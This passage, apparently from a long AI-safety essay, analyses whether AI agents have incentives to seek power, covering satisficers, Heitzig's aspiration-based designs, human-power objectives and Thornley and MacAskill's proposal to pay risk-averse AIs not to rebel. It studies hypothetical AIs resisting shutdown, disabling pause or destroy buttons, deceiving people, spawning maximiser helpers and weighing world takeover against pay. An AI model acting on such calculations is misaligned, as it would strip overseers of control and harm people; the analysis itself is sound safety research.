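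Tarsney defends a more general version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. In his model, an agent makes a finite series of choices, with chance events in between, and ends at one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan gives a probability for every outcome. The agent's power depends on the range of probability distributions it can bring about. Its utility function is random, subject to three conditions:

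- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the function equally likely.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the agent's.
- The agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

He then compares four ways in which one option could give more power than another.

| The more powerful option offers | How a random agent chooses between the two |
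|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and something more | More likely to choose it |
| Everything the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and something more | At least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of everything the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | More likely to choose it |

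Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make it valuable by definition, since the ability to pursue your ends effectively, with no downside, is trivially worth having. Tarsney replies that his results, though simple, also apply to choices where gaining power does have a downside. If an option offers room to improve in every direction, nearly every agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. But he doesn't calculate how small the risk must be, and he concedes that real choices rarely add possibilities without removing any.

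To apply these results to survival, Tarsney assumes that an agent that stays alive could get the same prospects as a dead one by doing nothing, which he admits is an idealisation. An idle AI in a data centre isn't quite equivalent to one that is off, since people may fear it and rivals may attack it. Staying on is still probably better for most random goals if those differences are small, but the comparison no longer follows from his theorem if they are large.

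When options involve different kinds of power, even the direction of the tendency can change. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others a chance of 1/6.

| Agent's utilities | Rule one out | Make one more likely |
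|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes every outcome but one does better by ruling out the bad one, while an agent that likes only one outcome does better by making that one likelier. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change either result. To predict the agent's choice, we need to know what sort of utility function it has, but not which outcomes it likes.

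Tarsney thinks his theorems may be relatively uninformative about an AI in a world of many competing powers. Even near-absolute power needn't come at other people's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has disempowered anyone. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one person's power limits another's.

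### Applying a count to one objective

Counting goals is most useful when we know how an agent decides but not what it wants. If training could have given an AI many different goals with similar probabilities, and nearly all of them favour staying on, we should expect it to resist shutdown unless we have evidence to the contrary. The count also gives us reason to doubt that an AI can be made safe just by replacing its maximiser with a rule that uses the same expected utilities differently.

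For an objective that people have chosen, the number of relabellings matters much less. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 relabellings give an AI an incentive to resist shutdown, and that the designer's intended objective doesn't. If the designer succeeds 99 times in 100 and otherwise gets a relabelling at random, the chance of an AI with an incentive to resist is just under 1 per cent. If the proportion rises to 999,999 in a million, the chance is still just under 1 per cent, because it depends almost entirely on how often the designer fails.

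If we know the objective, we can compare the policies directly. With the earlier figures, an AI that has to make exactly 15 widgets gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 96 per cent. That threshold stays the same no matter how many other objectives would make a takeover more attractive.

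## Does settling for good enough remove the incentive?

A maximiser keeps looking for a better plan, however good its current one is. A satisficer settles for one that is good enough, as people often do when they buy the first cheap kettle that works. Turner and Tadepalli proved that one kind of satisficer, which picks at random from the options above a threshold, still favours power under most relabellings of its objective. For satisficers that choose differently, whether power is useful depends on the details.

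### Two meanings of "enough"

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer, here called a threshold satisficer, that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, it is content when it is 90 per cent sure of having made 10 paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no reason to make more or to keep counting the ones it has. Armstrong distinguishes this agent from one that maximises a utility with a ceiling, here called a capped maximiser. If the ceiling is 9, a tenth paperclip adds nothing to the capped maximiser's utility.

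A reader's comment under the post expressed the difference in symbols. E stands for the expected value, and min for the smaller of two numbers:

threshold satisficer's score = min(E(paperclips), 9)

capped maximiser's score = E(min(paperclips, 9))

The commenter then imagined a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and otherwise none. The expected number is 10, so the threshold satisficer finds the gamble acceptable, although it will almost certainly produce no paperclips. The capped maximiser counts the prize as only 9 paperclips, so the gamble is practically worthless to it and it would much rather make 9 paperclips in the usual way.

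An attempt to take over the world can be a gamble of this kind. Suppose the threshold is 15 widgets, a successful takeover yields a billion and a failed one yields none. The threshold satisficer accepts the attempt if its chance of success is above about one in 67 million. It also accepts the ordinary policy, which averages 15. It has no incentive to seek power in the sense used so far, because it doesn't score better by doing so, but it has no reason to avoid power either. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition doesn't specify. Another commenter complained that this means a satisficer isn't well defined, and suggested that a good enough tie-breaking rule might make one safe.

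The capped maximiser does have an incentive to seek control, though usually a weak one. Suppose it maximises min(w, 15) and the factory averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 3. Shortfalls lower its score by about 1.2 on average and surpluses add nothing, so it scores about 13.8. Full control would give it 15 and a failed attempt 0, so trying for control is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 8 per cent. However, this agent can easily guard against shortfalls by overproducing, which an agent with an exact target can't do. If it raises the average to 21, it falls short so rarely that it scores about 14.97, and trying for control is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 0.2 per cent. Overproduction wouldn't help against a fire or a strike. If something closed the factory one year in 50, the limit would rise to about 2 per cent.

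### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Armstrong's main worry was that a satisficer able to change its own program might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser of a utility U always takes the decision with the highest expected U, whereas a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser:

expected U with a maximiser in charge ≥ expected U with a satisficer in charge

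If a satisficer's strategy for reaching its threshold is complicated but rewriting itself is simple, it may be easier for the satisficer to become a maximiser, which would then carry out the strategy. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless designers have very carefully banned every variant of this self-rewriting.

The inequality shows that rewriting would be good enough whenever staying the same would be. It doesn't show that the satisficer would prefer to rewrite itself, since a threshold satisficer doesn't care how far it exceeds the threshold. The argument therefore rests on the claim that rewriting is easier, which matters only if the agent takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of or has some reason to save effort. In the discussion, someone asked why a satisficer that already expected to do well enough wouldn't be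 satisfied to remain one. The reply was that if this satisfied it forever, it would never get anything done. That is a fair point about an agent that hasn't yet found a plan, but one that has found an adequate ordinary plan can carry it out.

Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold in future doesn't fix this. Once its expected utility was high enough, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information could lower that expectation.

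A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which rewriting is the only way to reach the threshold. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, and she takes part in a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, because 9 is enough. A maximiser would hold out for the 10. Before the toss, her expected winnings are:

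if she stays a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

if she becomes a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second figure reaches her threshold, so she rewrites herself.

The example assumes that Sally always takes the first offer that is good enough. By Armstrong's definition she could also refuse the 9, since the 10 that follows passes the threshold too. Another reader noted that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she chooses a complete strategy before the game and keeps to it, because "refuse the first prize" is a strategy with an expected value of 9. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer planning this way would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. It does in the game show, but only because the threshold is exactly the best result Sally can expect. If her threshold were 8.5, taking the first prize would also be good enough, and she would choose by her usual tie-breaking rule.

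A threshold satisficer's incentive to seek power depends on how high the threshold is. In a factory that could easily average 20 widgets, the AI can meet a threshold of 15 with many ordinary strategies. If the threshold is 10,000, only strategies that dominate the widget industry will meet it, and the satisficer has as strong a reason to pursue them as a maximiser.

Several commenters objected that Armstrong's argument depends on how he defines a satisficer. A capped maximiser with a ceiling of 9 wouldn't rewrite itself in the game show, because it values 10 paperclips no more than 9 and scores 8.5 either way. One commenter argued that "being satisfied" belongs inside the utility function. If designers leave it outside, he said, the agent will see it as an obstacle and remove it when it can, much as someone who wants only money would suspend the law if he could. Armstrong replied that the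 remaining disagreement was mostly about words, since the commenter's satisficers are already maximisers and his own tend to become them.

Both accepted that summary, but it leaves out a practical difference. A widget maximiser would try to take over the world even if its chance of success were one in 67 million, while a capped maximiser with the same factory would try only if its chance were at least 92 per cent. We can infer little about whether a maximiser will seek power without knowing what it maximises.

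### Adding an upper bound

In 2017 Armstrong described an agent that has to keep its expected utility between two bounds. A commenter in the 2011 discussion had suggested a similar agent, which scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. Such an agent has a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because if a maximiser could make a billion paperclips, putting one in charge would push the expected number far above 11 and the agent would score 0.

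This works only when a maximiser would exceed the upper bound. In the game show, the best possible result is 9, which lies between the bounds, so becoming a maximiser would be acceptable, though no better than staying the same. The upper bound also applies only to the agent's own utility, so it doesn't stop the agent from building a maximiser of something else.

Bounds on the expected number of widgets differ from the accepted ranges in the earlier examples, which applied to the actual number. Suppose the bounds are 14 and 16, and the AI tosses a fair coin to decide whether to make 5 widgets or 25. The expected number is 15, so the plan satisfies the bounds, although the AI will never make between 14 and 16 widgets. If the range applied to the actual number, this plan would score nothing.

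The example also shows why the agent isn't equivalent to an ordinary maximiser. It prefers the coin toss to making either 5 or 25 for certain. No agent that maximises the expected value of some utility could have both preferences, because the value of the toss would be the average of the values of the two results, and an average can't be higher than both. Omohundro argued that AIs able to rewrite themselves would end up maximising one consistent objective. An agent with two bounds on its expected utility seems to be an exception.

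But as with a variance target, an agent that recalculates after the toss has a reason to toss again, because 25 is above its upper bound. A usable design needs a rule for setting the agent's target after each lucky or unlucky outcome.

### Passing a target on

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project to design agents that don't maximise. Its agents receive aspirations, which are goals stated as constraints. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. Heitzig's team distinguishes this from satisficing, in which more is still better but the agent stops before reaching the maximum.

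*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) presents the project's simplest design, in which the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. If the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy could achieve, the agent can meet it trivially by choosing at random whether to maximise or minimise the quantity from then on, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. Heitzig and colleagues warn that an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

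Their algorithm avoids this by choosing intermediate actions where it can and adjusting the target as it goes. At each step the agent does the following:

1. For each action, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve after taking that action.
2. It gives each action a target. This is the current target if the action's range includes it, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
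3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and one whose target is no lower.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
5. When it sees what has happened, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the new range.

In the team's example, a household robot has to buy 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, which always works, take the bus, which gets there in time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy either three apples or six.

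| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One way for the robot to average 2.5 apples is to walk to the market with a probability of 5/6 and buy three apples, and otherwise stay at home (5/6 × 3 = 2.5). Another is to take the bus, which reaches the market two times out of three. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is also a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It can meet this target by buying six apples with a probability of 1/4 and three otherwise. The overall average is then 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

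Heitzig and colleagues prove that the algorithm always meets a feasible target. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. If the agent will meet its target from every later situation, the probabilities in step 4 give the right average now, and the rescaling in step 5 makes good and bad luck cancel out. The proof requires that the agent's model of the world predicts the chances correctly, that there are finitely many states and that the agent never returns to an earlier state. Including the time in each state's description easily satisfies the last condition, but a model that accurate is much harder to get outside a toy example.

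The guarantee doesn't rule out extreme behaviour. If the target lies outside an action's range, step 2 moves the target to one end of that range, and an agent that takes the action will behave like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. The robot that walks to the market becomes a minimiser of apples, which is harmless only because the minimum there is three.

Step 5 can also go wrong if the ranges include what the agent could do with enormous power. Suppose an AI with a target of 15 widgets takes an action that is equally likely to put it in control of the world, where it could make up to a billion, or to leave it with an ordinary factory, where it could make up to 20. The rule keeps the average at 15 by setting the target at about 30 if the AI controls the world and almost zero if it has the ordinary factory. Heitzig and colleagues suggest calculating the ranges from more moderate policies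 than those that fully maximise or minimise. That would help here, but the designer would have to decide which policies count as moderate.

### What the target leaves open

Unlike Armstrong's AI, which has an exact target, an agent that only needs an expected output of 15 isn't penalized for variance. It can make 15 every day (variance 0) or choose with equal probability between making 5 and making 25 (variance 100). An ordinary factory that averages 15 with a standard deviation of 3 already meets the target, so the AI would gain nothing from a takeover that steadied its output.

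The basic algorithm is also indifferent between the two ways of shopping for apples. Walking or staying at home gives a variance of 1.25, while taking the bus gives 4.25.

This removes the incentive Armstrong identified but doesn't create any incentive to leave people in control. An AI that took over the world and then made 15 widgets a day would meet the target too. So would an AI that made nothing unless it won a random draw with a 15 in a billion chance, in which case it would take over and make a billion.

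The customers will also want steadier output than the target requires. The apple-buying household tolerates variation because surpluses and shortages even out over many weeks, but Heitzig and colleagues expect that it would want the variance to be small, and they leave that to later designs. If the designer adds this requirement as a limit, such as a standard deviation of at most 3, the AI has no reason to go further once it has met the limit. A preference for less variance would make any further reduction an improvement, so Armstrong's argument would apply again. Even a limit can create pressure if ordinary means can't satisfy it, just as a threshold of 10,000 widgets does.

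Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extended the design to several quantities at once in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. For example, an agent might be told to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination, for at most one euro each. The agent has to keep the expected totals within a set of acceptable combinations, without adding them up into a single score.

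This also improves on a shortcut from the 2011 discussion. Someone had suggested that an agent with many things to satisfy would find it hard to neglect what people care about. The reply was that several thresholds reduce to one, since the agent can satisfice the smallest surplus among them. But this single test is stricter than the original thresholds. Suppose two factories must each average 15 widgets a day, and a daily coin flip determines which one gets the better steel and makes 20 while the other makes 12. Each factory averages 16, so both meet their thresholds. But every day one of them is 3 short, so the expected smallest surplus is −3 and the combined test fails.

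Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps the expected totals acceptable whenever this is possible, again in a finite world that the agent models correctly and never revisits. The agent first finds a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities, whose expected totals surround an acceptable point, and then steers between them. Each pass of the search for these policies takes computation proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. The computation at each later step is proportional to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. It rises with at most about the fourth power of the number of quantities when the acceptable set has the simplest shape. They could not prove how many passes the search takes. In simulations with small random worlds, the number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and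 they conjecture that this holds more widely.

These are good results for a planning algorithm, but a detailed model of a real factory, let alone the world economy, would have far too many states to list. Dima and colleagues expect that learning methods could approximate the necessary figures, and report encouraging preliminary experiments with a single quantity. The guarantee wouldn't automatically carry over to an approximation.

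A guarantee about averages can also protect people less than it seems to. If five people can stop the factory's machinery and the target is an expected five, the AI must make sure all five keep that ability, because the number can't exceed five. If ten people can stop it and the target is still an expected five, the AI could toss a coin to decide whether all ten keep that ability or all ten lose it.

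### Choosing the safer plan

Many plans meet an aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them, whereas a maximiser usually has only one best plan. Heitzig and his colleagues see this freedom as the main advantage of their approach.

One criterion Dima and colleagues propose is disordering potential, which they relate loosely to power-seeking. It is the amount of uncertainty about the future that the agent could create if it tried, measured as entropy. Suppose an agent has three either-or choices left, each sequence of choices leads to a different future, and the world has no other source of chance. Its disordering potential is 3 bits, or zero if it is switched off. Preferring plans with a low disordering potential should therefore steer an AI away from positions of great power.

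However, the measure also includes uncertainty from everyone else. If five workers each make one either-or choice a day that the AI can't predict, they contribute 5 bits a day, and locking them up would remove those bits. An AI that minimised disordering potential would have to weigh that reduction against the extra disorder it could cause with such control over people. Armstrong's worry about variance could therefore apply to a criterion intended for safety.

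Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any safety criterion outright, because optimising it too hard could have unintended consequences. They suggest that the agent choose a plan at random, with a plan's probability falling exponentially as it does worse on the criteria. How well this works depends on how many bad plans there are. Suppose one safe plan has a penalty of 0 and a million dangerous plans each have a penalty of 10. If each point of penalty divides a plan's probability by e, about 2.7, the agent picks the safe plan only about 2 per cent of the time. If the divisor is about 6.4, it picks the safe plan about 99 per cent of the time. To make the divisor large enough, a designer would need to know roughly how common dangerous plans are.

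### Turner's claim and Heitzig's reply

In 2021 Turner claimed that no scheme based on expected utility avoids the tendency to seek power under most relabellings. Heitzig accepted this for maximisers, satisficers and quantilisers, but not for his own designs. He hadn't seen a formal proof of the general claim, and he suspected that the argument depended on the agent picking at random from some set of policies. His agents would choose using explicit safety criteria, so he didn't see how the argument applied to them.

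The general theorem described earlier requires only that an agent's choice depend solely on the options' expected utilities, not that it be random. An agent that also considers how much disorder it could cause doesn't meet that condition, so Heitzig seems to be right that his designs escape the theorem's conclusion, though not quite for the reason he gave. The most basic version of his algorithm, which picks its two candidate actions arbitrarily, escapes it only if the arbitrary rule happens to favour ordinary actions.

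A safety criterion changes the result for the robot that had to choose between a cherry on the left and an apple or a banana on the right. The scores are again 10, 5 and 0. Suppose the robot must achieve an expected score of exactly 5 and, within that constraint, goes left as often as it can. If the cherry is worth 5, it always goes left. If the cherry is worth 10, it goes left half the time and takes the worthless fruit on the right the other half. If the cherry is worth 0, it goes left half the time and takes the fruit worth 10 the other half. Averaged over the six ways of assigning the scores to the fruits, it goes left two thirds of the time, compared with one third for a maximiser.

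| Target score | Average chance of going left |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 10 | 33% |

With a target of 5, no labelling makes the robot more likely to go right than left, so the tendency the theorem describes disappears. As the target rises, the robot has to go right more often, and at 10 it behaves exactly like a maximiser. Safety criteria can protect people only while the target leaves the agent a choice.

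Turner and Heitzig disagree less than this exchange suggests. Turner listed ways around his theorems, including a decision procedure with a built-in bias towards outcomes that don't require power. His example was an agent that imitates people. A safety criterion is another such bias, but it isn't yet known whether anyone can specify one that keeps working when the agent is very capable.

A limited target can also still be enormous. One critic described an AI that aims to make only a few trillion paperclips. People would try to shut it down, so stopping them first might still be its best way to reach the target. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem but said the system should refuse such a task. He thought the most powerful systems might need a human jury to approve their plans. He calls aspirations a potentially necessary ingredient of safety, but not a complete plan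 for it.

### Handing the job to a maximiser

An agent that doesn't maximise can still build one that does. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* thought this was the real danger. In his view, an easy and effective way to satisfice is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as possible, and the helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has reached its goal. Preventing the agent from changing its own code doesn't prevent this, since the helper is a separate program. Even a helper that isn't a maximiser would be dangerous if it made paperclips and copies of itself.

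Requiring the expected total to equal a target gives some protection. If the AI must make 15 widgets in expectation, it can't start a widget maximiser, because the expected total would be far too high. But it could start a helper that maximises −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. The helper would keep the expected total at 15 and, unlike the first AI, would have reason to reduce variance.

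The target also covers only a limited period. The apple-buying robot's task ends when it comes home, so nothing that happens afterwards counts towards the total. A helper that makes exactly 15 widgets by Friday and starts taking over the world on Saturday would satisfy the aspiration. A safety criterion could catch this only if the agent's model covered the time after the task and predicted what the helper would do.

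Heitzig's project acknowledged the problem and suggested that a rule against maximising would need a companion rule against causing other agents to maximise, but it left the companion rule outside its scope. Such a rule would be hard to write because companies, governments and much ordinary software maximise something. An AI that could never cause any of them to do so could hardly buy steel from a company, for example.

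### Maximising people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that an AI should try to increase the power of the people around it. This departs considerably from SatisfIA, in which designers are meant to state goals without any function to maximise. The AI again has an objective function, which it maximises only softly, and the protection comes largely from what that function measures.

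The AI doesn't try to guess what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates the chance that the person could achieve each one, allowing for human mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. In the version that Heitzig and Potham tested, it squares these chances and adds them up:

X = sum over possible goals of (chance of achieving the goal)²

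power in bits = log₂ X

A person who can choose between two certain results has X = 1² + 1² = 2, which is 1 bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has X = 4 × (½)² = 1, which is 0 bits. Squaring therefore rewards the AI for making people's choices reliable.

To account for several people, the AI adds up 1/X for each of them and tries to keep the total low. If two people have 1 bit each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes away the first person's last choice, that person's term rises from ½ to 1, so the total is above 1 however much power the second person gains. The AI therefore can't make up for leaving one person powerless by giving more power to someone who already has a choice.

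An AI that maximises softly usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes takes others. With Heitzig and Potham's setting, if one action has twice the expected loss of another, the AI is 32 times less likely to take it. They used soft maximisation to limit the harm if their measure left out some aspect of power, since a full maximiser might drive that aspect to an extreme, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

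A test of the idea used a small grid world with one robot and one person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The test shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from this objective alone. It provides little evidence about power-seeking, because the robot had no opportunity to gain power at the person's expense.

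Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other simple situations is more revealing, and some of it counts against their own proposal. An AI that does research for people might learn things that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. It might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them achieve more of their goals. If it had a pause button and a destroy button and could disable either, it would generally disable only the destroy button, because once destroyed it could never help anyone again. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button as well.

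This is close to the chess robot's reason for resisting shutdown, except that the goal is human power instead of chess. Heitzig and Potham argue that it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. They also write that, by definition, the AI would not disempower humans. That claim is too strong, because the definition covers only human power as the AI measures it. A person who can no longer switch off the AI has lost an important option, even if the AI calculates that they have gained others.

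The calculation also depends on the AI's model of people. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which could lead the AI to believe that people were gaining power when they weren't. They call for independent experts to try to make the approach fail before anyone relies on it.

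## Does making extra resources worth less make power unattractive?

A widget maximiser values the billionth widget as much as the first, so it attempts takeovers even when they will almost certainly fail. A designer can weaken this tendency by making each extra unit worth less to the AI than the one before. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value resources such as money and computing power in this way. Such an AI is risk-averse in resources, so it prefers a likely modest gain to an unlikely huge one. It needn't care about resources for their own sake, and might want them only to make paperclips.

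They recommend this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value. With α = 0.01 per dollar:

| Wealth | Utility |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0 |
| $40 | 0.33 |
| $100 | 0.63 |
| $394 | 0.98 |
| $1,000 | 0.99995 |
| The whole universe | practically 1 |

This AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the gamble's expected utility is only half of 0.63, or about 0.32. It would still take good bets, such as a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a certain $5.

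The same curve raises the chance of success the AI needs before it tries for control in the first widget example, where a maximiser needed only one in ten million. If the AI scores w widgets as 1 − e^(−0.01w), the ordinary policy's 100 widgets are worth 0.63 and control is worth 1, so the AI needs a 63 per cent chance. If the factory ordinarily made 500 widgets, the AI would need a chance of more than 99 per cent.

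However, this works only because the ordinary policy already gives the AI something it wants. If the ordinary policy were worth nothing to it, any chance of success would justify an attempt, however quickly extra resources lost value. A misaligned AI that wants paperclips may be in this position, since people would shut it down or modify it if it openly pursued its goal. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest paying AIs and letting them spend the money more or less as they like, so that they would have something to lose if a rebellion failed.

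### The price of cooperation

Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, which would give it vast wealth. A failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay the x dollars they promised and a 49 per cent chance that they will pay nothing. With α = 0.01, it prefers to cooperate if:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

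e^(−0.01x) < 0.01 / 0.51 = 1/51

x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393

Thornley and MacAskill's answer is about $394. This is the present value of all the AI's future pay, so a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough if the AI discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. With the same odds, a risk-neutral AI, which values every dollar equally, would want about 98 per cent of the universe.

To get the general condition, let p be the chance that the rebellion succeeds and q the chance of payment, both as the AI sees them. If success is worth practically 1, the AI cooperates when q(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than p. The bracket is always less than 1, so no payment is large enough unless q is greater than p. If it is, then:

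x > (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p))

The AI's choice now depends on how much more likely payment is than a successful rebellion, regardless of the size of the prize. The table assumes that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success.

| Chance of payment | Total pay needed, α = 0.01 | Total pay needed, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 60% | $179 | $1.79 million |
| 75% | $110 | $1.10 million |
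| 99% | $70 | $0.70 million |

An AI with the smaller α is close to risk-neutral about everyday sums. It is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Yet about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, would stop it from gambling for the universe. That would be affordable if the AI's daily work were worth much more. Developers don't have to choose α precisely, because a wide range of values would work.

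Thornley and MacAskill advise paying far more than the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI's beliefs or its attitude to risk. They also advise paying every running copy of an AI, since one copy may not care what another earns.

The probabilities in these calculations are the AI's own beliefs, so it has to trust the people who promise to pay it. Small sums help, because a capable AI will know that people can easily afford them. A developer can also build up a record of paying. But developers control nearly everything an AI sees, and both developers and users may make fake offers, so it isn't obvious how much the AI should trust a promise.

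### Why this particular curve?

Many utility curves make extra resources worth less. Economists call this one constant absolute risk aversion, and its most important feature is that it levels off. If an AI's utility were instead the natural logarithm of 1 + w, the curve would also flatten, but it would rise without limit. This AI would find an even chance of 10³⁰ dollars as attractive as a certain payment of about 10¹⁵ dollars, and a bigger prize would raise that amount further.

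The AI's savings also don't affect which gambles it accepts. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies every e^(−αw) term by the same number, so the ranking of the options stays the same. With a logarithmic curve, an AI would accept more risk as it got richer. The exponential curve also makes training easier, because a trainer can work out the right choice between two gambles without knowing what else the AI owns or expects to earn.

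Thornley and MacAskill agree that it looks unwise to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, but they argue that nothing in this preference would push an AI to change it. The AI still maximises the expected value of one consistent utility function, so Omohundro's argument about rivals exploiting inconsistent preferences doesn't apply. Considering many bets together wouldn't lead it to gamble either. If it would refuse each of a thousand independent bets when offered alone, it would also refuse them as a package, which isn't true of many other risk-averse agents.

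### Where the payments stop working

An AI that is nearly certain a rebellion would succeed will rebel if it is less certain of being paid for cooperating. If it puts its chance of success at 99.5 per cent and its chance of payment at 99 per cent, no payment is large enough to stop it. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this is true of extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, and those AIs could reveal that they are misaligned and help people align their successors. An AI would also be less confident of success if it suspected that its apparent opportunity to rebel was a test.

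Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an AI can steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success, or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. With risk aversion of α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of about 0.09 and cooperating about 0.50, so the AI cooperates. If α is above about 0.07, it steals. Raising the payment doesn't help, because $394 is already worth almost as much to such an AI as any larger sum. People would have to make the payment more certain or theft harder.

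Threats are harder to deal with than bribes. If the AI thinks its $394 wage has a 51 per cent chance of being genuine and an outsider's offer of the whole universe has at most a 50 per cent chance, the offer can't win it over. But the AI's utility has only an upper limit, so a threatened loss can be far larger than any bribe. Suppose the AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and its score w is the number of blue ones minus the number of red ones. With α = 0.01, a world containing 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. Even if refusing to give in to a threat raised the chance of that world by only one in 100 million, refusing would lower the AI's expected utility by about 4.9, whereas no salary could raise it by more than 1 from a starting score of zero.

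Thornley has replied to a critic that refusing an adversary would probably still be the AI's best way to avoid a catastrophe, because any message from an adversary might be a test by the developer and helping the adversary is also risky. This reply is plausible in many cases, but it depends on the AI's beliefs about everyone involved, whereas the payment calculation requires only two probabilities. Threats are much weaker against an AI whose worst possible outcome is having no resources, because an adversary can take away only what the AI has.

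The missing floor also affects obedience. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that an AI that cares only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good if it carried a tiny risk of a hellish future. The AI might even try to make humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained aim of maximising welfare, and prefer AIs that follow instructions within rules.

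### Would it remove people to remove uncertainty?

A concave curve, one that flattens as it rises, makes an AI dislike gambles. It also makes certainty more valuable, so Armstrong's argument about variance applies here too. An AI that wants paperclips might rebel to stop people's unpredictable choices from affecting the number of paperclips.

Thornley and MacAskill considered this objection and calculated how much more the AI would need. In their example, one dollar buys one paperclip, a successful rebellion gives exactly 1,000 paperclips, and every other outcome includes the same kind of random variation, Y, caused by people. Let N be the average of e^(−0.01Y), which grows as the variation becomes wilder. The expected amount by which each option falls short of a utility of 1 is:

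rebel: 0.50 × N + 0.50 × e^(−10)

cooperate: 0.49 × N + 0.51 × N × e^(−0.01x)

When N is huge, the e^(−10) term hardly matters. Cooperation is then better if 0.49 + 0.51e^(−0.01x) is less than 0.50, which is the condition from the original calculation. However unpredictable people are, the payment only has to rise from 392.95 paperclips to 393.18. This is because a failed rebellion exposes the AI to the same variation without any payment, and rebellion is slightly more likely to fail than cooperation is to go unpaid.

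This is a good answer to the objection as it applies to an all-or-nothing rebellion with a serious chance of failure. It doesn't cover safer ways of reducing uncertainty. If Y follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the AI values an uncertain number of paperclips as if it were a certain number equal to:

mean − ½ασ²

This penalizes variance, as an exact target does. With α = 0.01, reducing the standard deviation from 300 paperclips to 200 is worth 250 paperclips to the AI, which is large compared with a salary of 394.

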